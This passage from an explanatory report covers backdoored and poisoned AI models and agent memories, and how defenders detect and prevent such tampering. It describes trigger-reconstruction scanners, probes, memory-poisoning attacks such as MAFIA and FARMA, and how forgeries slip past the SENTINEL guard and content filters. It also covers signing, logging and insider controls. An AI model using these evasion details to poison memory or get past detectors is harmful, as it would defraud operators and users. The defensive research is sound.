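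A classifier trained on one model's runs was right 92.7% of the time on new runs of that model, but only 49.2% of the time on other models, which is no better than chance. A delay that is suspicious in one model can be normal in another, although Sanna acknowledges that some of the timing differences may come from the providers' servers. Training on all six models raised accuracy to 89.8%, and also giving the classifier the model's identity raised it to 90.6%. A company that switches models would therefore need new examples of attacks on the new model. Sanna reports that the final classifier missed 7.0% of attacks and wrongly flagged 7.1% of clean runs, which implies about 93% accuracy and doesn't quite match the 90.6% figure. None of the simulated attackers tried to evade the classifier.

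### Reconstructing the trigger

A search for triggers requires the model's files but, ideally, no knowledge of the attack. The search is difficult because there are so many possible triggers. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² phrases of five tokens, and trying them all at a million a second would take about a billion years.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that shortens the search for a trigger by getting the model to reproduce its training examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model generates the rest. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. Backdoored models tend to reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger, more exactly than clean examples. The scanner then looks for strings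 that recur in these outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers.

It places each candidate *x* before a few ordinary questions and computes

score(*x*) = average of (*γA* + *δH* + *ζD*)

where *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious. *A* is the attention that the question's tokens pay to the candidate, meaning how strongly the model draws on the candidate when it processes the question. It is low for a real trigger, which the model handles almost separately from the question. *H* is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*. With logarithms to base 2, four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2, and a single certain token gives 0. A trigger that forces a fixed reply therefore makes *H* small. *D* is the log-probability of the model's usual answer, which drops when a trigger replaces that answer with another. The scanner keeps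 the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them really changes the model's replies.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence. The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the other six backdoored models, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger for five.

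Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would correctly clear all 13 about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.05). The scanner also had some help in the test on insecure code, because its last step counted security flaws, which the researchers had to know to look for. At the insurer, the harmful output might be a wrongly approved claim, which would need a different check.

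The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because fragments of it often also activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use extra training to make the model ignore inexact versions of the trigger. Microsoft also warns that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

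A trigger that consists of a meaning rather than a fixed string is harder still. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, one was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have activated it. Scoring the texts with the help of a second model moved it up to second place, between two strings that were mostly numbers. An examiner would still have had to notice it and guess why it mattered. (This was not a full trial of Microsoft's scanner, because it used one sampling setting instead of 510.)

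Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the harmful action to the situation that causes it, such as the year being 2028. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Results from TrojAI

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models. Competing teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden collections of sound and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, mostly as AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

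Some teams looked for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This method was fast and worked best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison, but the oddities became too faint in large models. Searching for triggers took much more computing but remained more effective as models grew. Across 17 rounds, the best trigger-search result ranged from 0.71, for models that inspect network traffic, to 1.00 in several rounds, including one with language models.

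BAIT, one of four detectors with a perfect score in that round, looks for the attacker's fixed reply instead of the trigger. It tries every token as the first word of the reply and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own backdoored models, it caught 92% of one family, 77% of another and 43% of a third, and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. These results call for some caution because the team was comparing BAIT with its own scanner.

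But a detector with a perfect score in TrojAI's tests could still miss less reliable backdoors. Every backdoor in the language-model round had to work more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators later tried the four detectors with perfect scores on models whose backdoors worked less often, the worst result was close to guessing. A less reliable backdoor may be enough for an attacker. At the insurer, one that approved a third of an accomplice's false claims would still be profitable. In an earlier round, with models that answered questions about a text, weaker backdoors were almost as easy to detect as strong ones, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05. The problem may therefore depend on the type of model and detector.

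Even a perfect AUC doesn't tell a company where to set the threshold for an alarm, and the wrong threshold can produce many false alarms. Models that nobody has tampered with also have what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are accidental shortcuts that behave like triggers. For example, an image model may have learned to recognise cows by the grass around them. Such a shortcut is a real weakness, but finding one isn't evidence of tampering. Removing a confirmed backdoor without harming the model was still an unsolved problem when the programme ended.

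### Reading the model's internal activity

An examiner who has the weights can record the signals inside a model as it processes text. The simplest tool for interpreting them is a linear probe, which computes

*w* · *h* + *b*

and raises an alarm if the result passes a threshold. Here *h* is the list of signals at one layer of the model, and *w* and *b* are numbers learned from examples of normal and suspicious activity.

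*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which probes detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes were trained on general examples that did not include the trigger. On a live system the attacker supplies the trigger, so a probe only has to detect its effect, not find the trigger itself. Before an attack, however, there may be nothing unusual to detect, so the lack of an alert doesn't show that the model is sound.

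In the TrojAI evaluation, probes averaged an AUC of 0.998 when the backdoor's training examples put the attacker's reply immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the reply came at a random point later in the text. These probes had learned from examples containing the trigger, which an examiner normally doesn't have. In the auditing game, probes correctly identified one of the altered models, but double negatives from the unaltered models caused false alarms. An attacker who knows about a probe might train the model to avoid setting it off.

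Finding the signal for a trigger does not necessarily show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's signals down into many features, with only a few active at a time. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the change of language. Suppressing certain other features could prevent the switch.

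### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a hub has a million models and attackers have altered 100 of them. Its scanner catches 95% of altered models and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones.

| | Altered models | Sound models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The share of alarms that are real is

95 / 10,094 ≈ 0.94%

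or about one in 106. The scanner makes few mistakes on any given sound model, but there are nearly 10,000 sound models for every altered one.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Demonstrating that rate would require testing roughly 30,000 sound models without a false alarm, whereas Microsoft's test included 13. A second scanner with the same error rates could reduce the list to about 90 altered models and 100 sound ones, but only if the two scanners' errors were independent. A sound model with an accidental shortcut might well set off both.

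An alarm is still useful to somebody choosing a single model. It raises the estimated probability of tampering from one in 10,000 to about one in 106, and the insurer could pick another model. The hub, however, would have to investigate 10,094 publishers or accuse thousands of innocent ones.

False alarms make up a smaller share of alerts when attacks are more common. Sanna gives the example of a company with 10,000 agent sessions a day, 100 of them compromised. At the reported error rates, the classifier would catch 93 of the compromised sessions and wrongly flag about 703 others. Roughly one alarm in nine would be real, but someone would still have to review almost 800 sessions a day.

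### Auditing databases and memory

Stored records are easier to examine than weights because people can read them, and many have a source outside the database. An auditor at the insurer could compare each guidance note with the policy wording it summarises. The auditor should also check that every policy wording has its note, because reading only the notes won't reveal a deleted one. Recomputing each record's vector from its text would expose an altered vector.

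Agent memory is harder to check this way. For example, if an entry records that an earlier stage validated some patient data, an auditor can verify this only if that stage kept its own log somewhere the attacker couldn't write to. Without such a log, the auditor has to look for signs of forgery in the entry itself or in how it compares with others.

Looking for outliers can work when forgeries are rare, but it can also flag genuine exceptions. At the insurer, the exclusion for unheated houses might be the only note saying that a burst pipe isn't covered. A-MemGuard, the majority-based defence described earlier, flagged nearly half of the genuine records in the MAFIA tests. Karamchandani and colleagues also tried a more computationally demanding version that uses a language model as judge, but FARMA still succeeded in every trial on the medical agent.

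Filters that judge each record by its wording did no better against MAFIA's forgeries, which read like ordinary facts. Chen and colleagues tested nine filters on forged records and on 60 genuine ones. These six show the range:

| Filter | Forged records flagged | Genuine records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 1.1% | 0% |
| Language model told what to look for | 3.3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40.0% | 31.7% |
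| Filter for improbable text | 43.3% | 20.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

The filters that didn't flag genuine records missed nearly every forgery, and those that caught most forgeries also flagged most genuine records. Chen and colleagues also tried a judge that was given the exact form of the forgeries. It caught every variant but also flagged every legitimate record of a merger between two entries. Records of true and false mergers can have the same wording, so the auditor would have to check the original patient files.

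SENTINEL, the defence that Karamchandani and colleagues built against FARMA, seems much better at first. It stopped nearly all the attacks and rejected no genuine entries, although the test covered only 326 entries, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.9%. Its main component is the Reasoning Guard.

The Reasoning Guard looks for five signs of forgery, such as stock phrases or a claim of more earlier runs than the memory contains. It computes

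*F* = 0.2 × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ + *s*₅)

where each *s* is the strength of one sign, from 0 to 1, and rejects an entry if *F* is above 0.5. At least three signs must therefore be present. FARMA's first forgeries show exactly three, so removing any one of them would be enough to get past the guard. This helps explain why paraphrasing the forgeries was enough to defeat it.

Probes may help detect poisoned content when its wording isn't suspicious. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that signals in a model's middle and later layers can help identify poisoned content while the model is reading it, and that probes for one model worked to some extent on another. Probes of this kind look for signs that the model is treating text from a document as an instruction from the user. They would probably be less useful against false facts, which the model can use without mistaking them for instructions.

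An auditor can also replay questions whose correct answers are known and investigate any answer that changes. If a forged record affects one question in 1,000, the chance that 200 randomly chosen questions include an affected one is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

The insurer could improve its chances by concentrating on questions that decide large payments, since a thief would most want to change those answers. When an answer changes, the auditor can remove the retrieved records one at a time and ask again to find the one responsible. This fails if several forgeries support the same answer, because removing one leaves the others. Running the task with an empty memory, as Karamchandani and colleagues did to measure their attack, would expose the forgeries' combined effect. However, an agent is supposed to act differently when it has memories, so the auditor would still have to work out whether the difference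 came from a forgery or from something the agent had legitimately learned.

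## Limiting and verifying who changes what

Audits catch tampering only after it happens, and they miss a good deal of it. A company can also limit who can change stored state and keep proof of which version it approved. Suppose an engineer at the insurer wants to replace the claims model with a newly trained version. In a well-run company, the change would have to pass several controls, the first of which apply before the engineer touches anything.

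### Access and approval

Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its work requires. At the insurer, handlers could suggest edits to guidance notes but not publish them, and the data team could add training examples but not put a model on the servers. The customer-lookup tool could read customer records but not the agent's memory. At ByteDance, according to the intern's former colleagues, team members could write to one another's directories.

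Restricting permissions doesn't protect against people whose job is to make the changes. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* describes a design in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker for it, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time. This also makes a stolen password less useful, because the account can't change these systems until a coworker agrees.

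How much protection a second person adds depends on who picks that person. Suppose one engineer in a hundred would help with tampering. If software assigns the approver at random, a dishonest engineer has a 1% chance of getting a willing one. If the engineer can choose among 20 colleagues, the chance that at least one of them is willing is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

although asking the wrong colleague could expose the plan.

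Approvers also need to understand what they are approving. They can compare two versions of a system prompt, but a weights file is billions of numbers, and they can only confirm that it came from the expected training run and passed its tests. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want several people to authorise each deployment, and somebody independent to verify that the model in production matches the authorised checkpoint. Software also has to enforce the approval process, because people can bypass it otherwise, as somebody did with xAI's review process for prompts in May 2025.

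### Logs that administrators cannot rewrite

The approval and the change should both leave a log entry. An ordinary log is a file, and an administrator who can edit the system prompt can often edit the log too. One protection is write-once storage, which accepts new entries but never alters old ones. Another is to chain the entries together:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry and *H* computes a digest. Each digest depends on the one before it, so altering entry 40 changes every digest from *h*₄₀ onwards. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute them all. The company can detect this by sending the latest digest every few minutes to a system that the administrator can't write to, perhaps at another firm. A recomputed chain wouldn't match the digests saved there.

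A protected log preserves whatever the software writes to it, including false information. In the alleged ByteDance sabotage, for example, write-once storage would have preserved the false step sizes.

### Signing a checkpoint

Suppose the insurer's data team has finished its extra training on old claims and saved the result as a folder of files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, describes how to protect such a folder. A program computes a digest of every file, including the tokenizer and the chat template, and lists the digests in a manifest. The head of the data team then signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly that list.

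Before loading the model, the server checks that the signer is somebody the company trusts to approve models. It then verifies the signature, recomputes the digests from the files on its disk and compares them with the manifest. A single mismatch is enough for it to refuse. With invented, shortened digests for the weights file, three cases look like this:

| What happened | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest on the server | Result |
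|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7c1e… | 7c1e… | The model loads |
| An administrator swapped the weights after signing | 7c1e… | b904… | The server refuses |
| A clerk poisoned the old claims before training | e35a… | e35a… | The model loads |

In the third case, training on the poisoned claims produced a backdoored model, and the team computed that model's digest and signed it. The signature check works as designed, correctly showing who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance or robustness, which depend on its training and data.

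Poisoning has to be caught before signing, and filters for training data need to be extremely accurate. Banerjee and Aarne assume that 250 poisoned documents are enough even for a much larger model. If so, an attacker facing a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned documents would need to plant 250,000. That is harder, but still only about 0.0003% of the data for a model with 5 trillion weights.

Unsigned digests would protect against accidents but not against an administrator, who could replace the recorded digest along with the file. The private signing key must therefore be kept where the administrator can't reach it. Long-lived keys sometimes leak, so CoSAI favours short-lived certificates, which the OpenSSF project Sigstore provides. These certificates don't help if attackers control the official release system, as those behind Miasma did.

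CoSAI recommends signing a model when training ends and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with it in between. Customers should verify the model as late as possible, ideally just before loading it from disk into memory.

CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model is true only if the customer knows whose signature to expect. Otherwise, somebody who takes over an abandoned publisher's name can sign a malicious model with a new key, and the signature will be mathematically valid.

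### Provenance records

A provenance record is a signed statement of how a model was made. For the insurer's model, it would list the training settings and the digests of the claims file, the starting model and the training software. The record wouldn't reveal that the claims were poisoned, but if somebody discovered the poison a year later, the insurer could use it to find every model trained on that file and see who supplied the file. The signer could lie in the record, but customers who discover a false claim can stop trusting that signer.

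Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated any synthetic data, since hidden preferences pass most easily between related models. They would also like a record of every training step, including the weights before and after it, but they expect storage to be a major obstacle. One copy of a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes 14 gigabytes, so keeping a copy from each of 100,000 steps would take 1.4 million gigabytes, before counting the rest of the record.

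### Why an outsider can't rebuild the model and compare

An outsider can often check a claim about where ordinary software came from by rebuilding it, because the same source code and tools can produce an identical file. Retraining an AI model seldom produces an identical file, even when everyone is honest.

One reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds the result to 100, and the same happens when it adds the other 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors split each sum among thousands of small units and may combine the partial results in a different order each time. The next training step then starts from slightly different weights, and the differences grow over many steps. Restarting after a hardware fault or using a different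 number of machines can introduce further differences.

Two untampered runs can therefore produce models that behave similarly but have different weights throughout. Changing even one bit changes the digest, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering. The outsider could accept small differences, but a targeted edit to the weights might be small enough to be accepted too.

Engineers can force a fixed order of operations, though this usually slows the run. Banerjee and Aarne want more research on training runs that outsiders can reproduce and audit. An outsider would still need the same data, hardware and software, and enough money to repeat the run. RAND (2024) cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4. Even an exact match would not rule out poisoned data, because retraining on the same data would reproduce the same backdoor.

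### Attestation of what is running

An administrator might leave the signed files alone and alter the program that checks them so that it always reports success. Hardware attestation moves part of the check into the processor. When the server starts, the processor computes digests of the software it is about to run, and of the weights if engineers have configured it to do so. It signs the digests with a key that the administrator can't extract. A separate computer compares the digests with an approved list and can withhold customer data, or the key that decrypts the weights, if anything differs.

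The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that the next step for protecting weights was a related technology, confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while the processor works on it. They considered it feasible in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024.

In October 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported a prototype of a different kind of check, which runs on its production systems and tests whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) explains that sophisticated attackers may one day break in and modify its models after training, to sabotage the company's work or make the models serve the attackers' goals. While building the prototype, the company began signing all text tokens passed between its internal systems, which exposed one rare, harmless fault. This is encouraging evidence that such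 a check can run on a large live service, but the announcement gives no results against a deliberate attack and no way for outsiders to repeat the check.

Attestation and output checks both depend on the approved list, so anyone who can edit the list can approve a corrupted model. They also don't protect against a forged guidance note, because the system will retrieve and rely on the note even when the program and model are unaltered.

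### How the controls compare with the attacks

The table assumes that each control works as intended and that the attacker acts alone.

| Control | Stops | Reveals | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Edits outside a person's job, such as changes to a colleague's training files | Little by itself | Edits by people whose job includes them; false memories that an agent writes itself |
| Second approver | A lone edit to a prompt, a database record or deployed weights | Suspicious requests that a colleague refuses | Poison that looks harmless, such as Phantom Transfer's |
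| Protected log | Nothing | Which account made a change, and when | Poisoned web pages; changes that bypass the logged route |
| Checksum against a protected record | Nothing, unless software acts on a mismatch | A swapped file, an edited fact or an altered chat template | Anything changed before the record existed |
| Signature check before loading | The same file changes, and a model from an unexpected publisher | Which key approved the file | Poisoned training data; a publisher's own backdoor; releases through a hijacked publishing system |
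| Provenance record | Models made from data or software that company policy forbids | Which models used data later found to contain poison | Poison that nobody has recognised; false statements by the signer |
| Attestation | Unapproved software or weights on a server that needs a key to start | A mismatch between the approved and the running version | False database records; bits flipped in memory after the measurement |

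The controls are strongest against a lone insider or an intruder who changes a finished item. Nearly all of them fail to stop poisoning by outsiders, which doesn't use write access to the company's systems, or false memories planted through a conversation, which the agent saves using permissions it properly holds.

### Who signs models, and what RAND's levels cover

The main standard for signing models comes from OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software. OpenSSF released its model-signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). In June it followed with a format that works for models of any type and size (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own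 models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

OpenSSF also describes a prototype with Google's model hub Kaggle that signs models automatically during upload. Publishers don't have to do any extra work, which should help adoption. But if uploading a model is enough to get it signed, someone who steals a publisher's password can probably get models signed too. These announcements also don't show how many customers verify signatures, which offer no protection unless someone checks them. In September 2025 CoSAI still listed signed provenance records as a feature for future versions.

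RAND's security levels are the usual reference for how well a developer protects its models. They come from a 2024 report based partly on interviews with 32 experts. The levels range from SL1, which covers protection against amateur attackers, to SL5, which covers protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. SL3 is the first level to include insider threats. It calls for approval by several people, frequent comparison of systems with a clean reference copy, and an insider-threat programme. SL4 adds confidential computing, hardware protection for logs and occasional tests of employees' integrity. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time.

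The RAND report covers the theft of weights and explicitly excludes the protection of integrity. Many of its controls help with both, but some help only against theft. Limiting how fast data can leave a server is a good defence against theft, because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. A tamperer needs to move far less data, and moves it into the server. The 20,480 numbers that describe a ROME edit to GPT-J fit in about 41 kilobytes. A developer could therefore reach a high RAND security level and still have weak defences against poisoned data or a rogue edit.

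### What the leading companies have committed to

Anthropic has published the most on insiders. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong case that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The case should account for unauthorised modification of models. This would probably require controls on everyone up to the chief executive and security at about SL4. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly be able to automate AI research as soon as early 2027, but it does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers do not.

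By 1 January 2027, Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for signs of sabotage or manipulated training, whether by people or by AI systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, but this is the company's assessment of itself.

Anthropic's earlier security commitments did not cover all insiders. Until May 2025, the attackers its main security standard had to withstand excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. That month, Anthropic widened the exclusion to insiders who were either sophisticated or working for a state (Anthropic, 2026, policy change history). In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) quote Anthropic's statement from February 2026 that defending against such insiders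 would take more investment than it had yet made.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind address the subject more briefly in the frameworks that Delaney and colleagues cited in April 2026. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to withstand malicious actors inside and outside the company, as well as misaligned models. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, describes possible measures for important internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. The potential insider in that case is the AI system itself. Neither passage explains how the company would stop an employee from altering a model.

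### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act addresses poisoning most directly in Article 15, which calls for high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or pre-trained components. For insurance, the Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so an assistant that checks claims for burst pipes probably falls outside it.

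Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also ensure adequate cybersecurity, and the EU's Code of Practice sets out one way to do this. According to Delaney and colleagues, companies that sign the Code must protect against insider threats, including sabotage by models, and describe all their security measures to the European AI Office. The Code binds only its signatories, but other developers still have to show that they comply with the AI Act.

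The nearest American equivalents are two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose texts are largely the same. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. But Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for these plans. A company must describe its practices and then follow them, so a modest plan is easier to comply with than an ambitious one.

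According to Delaney and colleagues, SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if somebody could soon be killed or badly hurt. Changing a model's weights without authorisation counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that found a dormant backdoor before it hurt anybody would apparently not have to report it under that provision.

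One criticism is that companies use these laws to promise less. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework that is weaker than its main policy and contains no binding commitments about how it uses models internally.

### Executives who can override the controls

All these controls rely on somebody being able to refuse an order. A chief executive can dismiss the approver, choose who holds the signing key or order staff to switch off a log. Banerjee and Aarne add that executives may influence the internal reviews that are supposed to catch them, and they cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as examples of power without accountability.

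Anthropic's policy has some of this weakness. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, give final approval to the reports on its models' risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, both see the reports. The trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers.

Independent evaluators can verify more if they work inside the company. By October 2026 Anthropic had committed to embedding such evaluators, with more access to its models and internal information than outsiders usually get. It also planned to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such access, including who would pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence.

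Such evaluators should be much harder to mislead than a reader of published reports. But they depend on records that the company keeps and, unless a law protects them, on its willingness to let them stay. They would be in a stronger position if they had something the company can't take back, such as hourly copies of the log's latest digest or one of two keys needed to sign a release. If they held a key, an executive could still order a change, but could not release it as an approved model without an outsider's agreement.

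Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report to regulators how many people can access the model weights, how the company monitors them, and which operations need several approvers. They would keep these reports confidential because a public version could help a malicious insider. Banerjee and Aarne want intelligence agency teams to test developers' infrastructure by attacking it, and private security companies to test frontier models by trying to poison them. They also suggest that governments buy from several developers, so that staff can use one company's model to check another's. This would help even if a corrupt executive were never caught.

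A serious objection to these controls is that they slow work down. Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of them do so enough to discourage companies from adopting them, and the experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity. Some of those experts thought SL3 was enough against every attacker. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed its study of isolated networks to work on more ordinary improvements, and doubted that isolation was feasible within the next year or two.

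But some controls are much easier to adopt than others. A server that reads a gigabyte a second can compute the digest of a 14-gigabyte model in 14 seconds, whereas isolating a network changes how everybody works. Companies have little excuse for skipping the easy controls because others are impractical.

A company can also reasonably drop a control if it knows the control adds nothing. Anthropic stopped routinely checking samples of its post-training data against the principles it trains its models on, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. That could mean the data was clean or that the check was weak. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad examples to see whether a filter catches them, which would help determine which explanation is right.

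Speed matters most in an emergency, such as when a harmful prompt is live and the second approver is asleep. Many companies let one person act alone in such cases, with an automatic alert to colleagues, a time limit and a review the next day. The exception has to be rare, or a dishonest administrator will declare an emergency to bypass the second approver. Researchers run too many experiments for a colleague to approve each one, so approval can wait until an experiment affects something that others rely on, such as shared training data, a common software library or the production model.

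Staff have good reason to dislike constant monitoring. Suppose the insurer has 3,000 employees, one of whom is a saboteur, and monitors them with software that catches 95% of saboteurs and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The software would flag about 30 innocent people. The insurer should therefore check a flagged change against an approved copy before questioning the employee. It can also limit monitoring to the systems that hold stored state and leave out private messages.

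Monitoring is especially risky when the suspect is an executive, because executives usually control it and could use it to find out which employee had contacted a regulator. Another common protection against insiders is to divide the work so that few people see the whole system, but Banerjee and Aarne note that this concentrates power in those few. Anthropic's policy lets staff report violations anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation, and SB 53 gives some employees of frontier developers legal protection when they report catastrophic risks. However, an anonymous channel is hard to trust if the person under suspicion can read the logs of who used it, so someone outside that person's control should run it.

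## How these threats compare with prompt attacks

A customer who hides an instruction in a letter and an administrator who rewrites a guidance note may have the same goal, such as getting the insurer's assistant to approve a claim. The administrator has much more power over the system, but there are far more customers. Researchers trying to work out which kind of attacker matters more have usually sorted attackers by their access.

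### How researchers classify attackers

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides attackers by the access they have when the attack runs. An external attacker can only alter material that the agent may fetch, such as a web page. A user-level attacker can prompt the agent directly or insert text into someone else's request. An internal attacker can access some or all of the agent's components, including its model and memory. Kim and colleagues consider internal attackers the most severe threat but "less practical", and external attackers highly realistic despite their limited access.

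This ranking comes from reasoning about access and not from counting attacks. The review covers 128 papers with 51 attack methods and 60 defences, but it doesn't give the number of attack methods in each class. The only figures available are the works it cites as examples:

| Attacker | Routes, with the number of works cited | Total |
|---|---|---|
| External | Indirect prompt attacks (6), malicious data (2), tampered tools (2) | 10 |
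| User-level | Direct prompt attacks (3) | 3 |
| Internal | Poisoned models (2), poisoned memory (4) | 6 |

Nineteen examples can't represent 51 methods reliably, and even a full count would only measure what researchers chose to study.

Some attacks also fit these classes badly. Kim and colleagues cite PoisonedRAG as an internal attack, yet a stranger could carry it out by editing Wikipedia. They treat tampered tools as external, although whoever controls a tool's code may have more power over an agent than most employees do. Backdoors are also hard to classify by access at the time of the attack, because the person who poisoned the training data may have had access only months earlier.

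*SoK* sorts attackers into five unranked classes: outsiders who talk to the agent, outsiders who control content it reads, supply-chain attackers, insiders, and attackers who have taken over a service the agent relies on, such as an email account. It notes that an insider could plant instructions in the system prompt or switch off logging before an attack, but it mostly considers insiders who weaken a system by accident rather than deliberately.

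The standard catalogues group attacks differently. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning sorts them by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, lists memory poisoning as a way to keep a foothold and has a separate entry for modifying an agent's configuration. These entries describe what happens to the system, so the same entry can cover both a dishonest administrator and someone who writes a malicious web page.

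OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection (the usual name for a prompt attack) first in its 2025 list for language-model applications. It ranks memory and context poisoning sixth in its 2026 list for agents, but neither rank measures how often these attacks occur.

### Frequency and damage

Threats can easily rank differently by severity than by frequency. Suppose 500,000 customers write to the insurer each year and one in 50,000, or ten in total, hides an instruction in the letter. If the assistant follows one of the ten, the insurer wrongly pays one claim a year.

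Suppose also that 40 employees can edit guidance notes, and that in any year each has a one-in-1,000 chance of rewriting a note to help an accomplice. The insurer should expect this about once in 25 years. But if the altered note affects 400 claims before anybody corrects it, the average is

0.04 × 400 = 16

wrongly paid claims a year. If somebody corrects the note after ten claims, the average falls to 0.4, and the letters become the bigger problem.

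These numbers are all invented, but the result depends heavily on how long an altered note survives, and the published rankings don't measure that. The insurer could estimate it from its own records by checking how long honest mistakes in its notes have lasted.

### The dispute over realistic access

Researchers disagree about access most directly in work on agent memory. Chen, Gao and colleagues designed MAFIA to work through ordinary queries because they think direct write access is rarely realistic. They argue that outside users of a deployed agent don't have database privileges. Karamchandani and colleagues gave FARMA's attacker direct write access and named three ways to get it: a compromised plugin or tool with permission to write to memory, a store shared by several users or agents, and an insider who can reach the memory database.

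The two positions are mostly about different people. Chen, Gao and colleagues are right that it's usually unrealistic to assume a customer can open the insurer's database, but a database administrator has that access as part of the job. Intruders sometimes get it too, as CodeWall's access to McKinsey's database showed.

MAFIA also needs unusual access, since it works only if different users share one memory. Chen, Gao and colleagues criticise AgentPoison partly because ordinary users can't usually reach other users' interactions, yet MAFIA reaches them through the shared memory. Giving each user a separate memory would stop MAFIA but not an administrator.

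Karamchandani and colleagues support their assumption with SpAIware and the ChatGPT plugin flaws, neither of which involved an insider. They also cite OWASP's entry on memory poisoning, which shows that security experts take the risk seriously but isn't an example of an actual attack. They therefore have good evidence for attacks through plugins and through agents that outsiders manipulate, but only common sense to support the claim about insiders.

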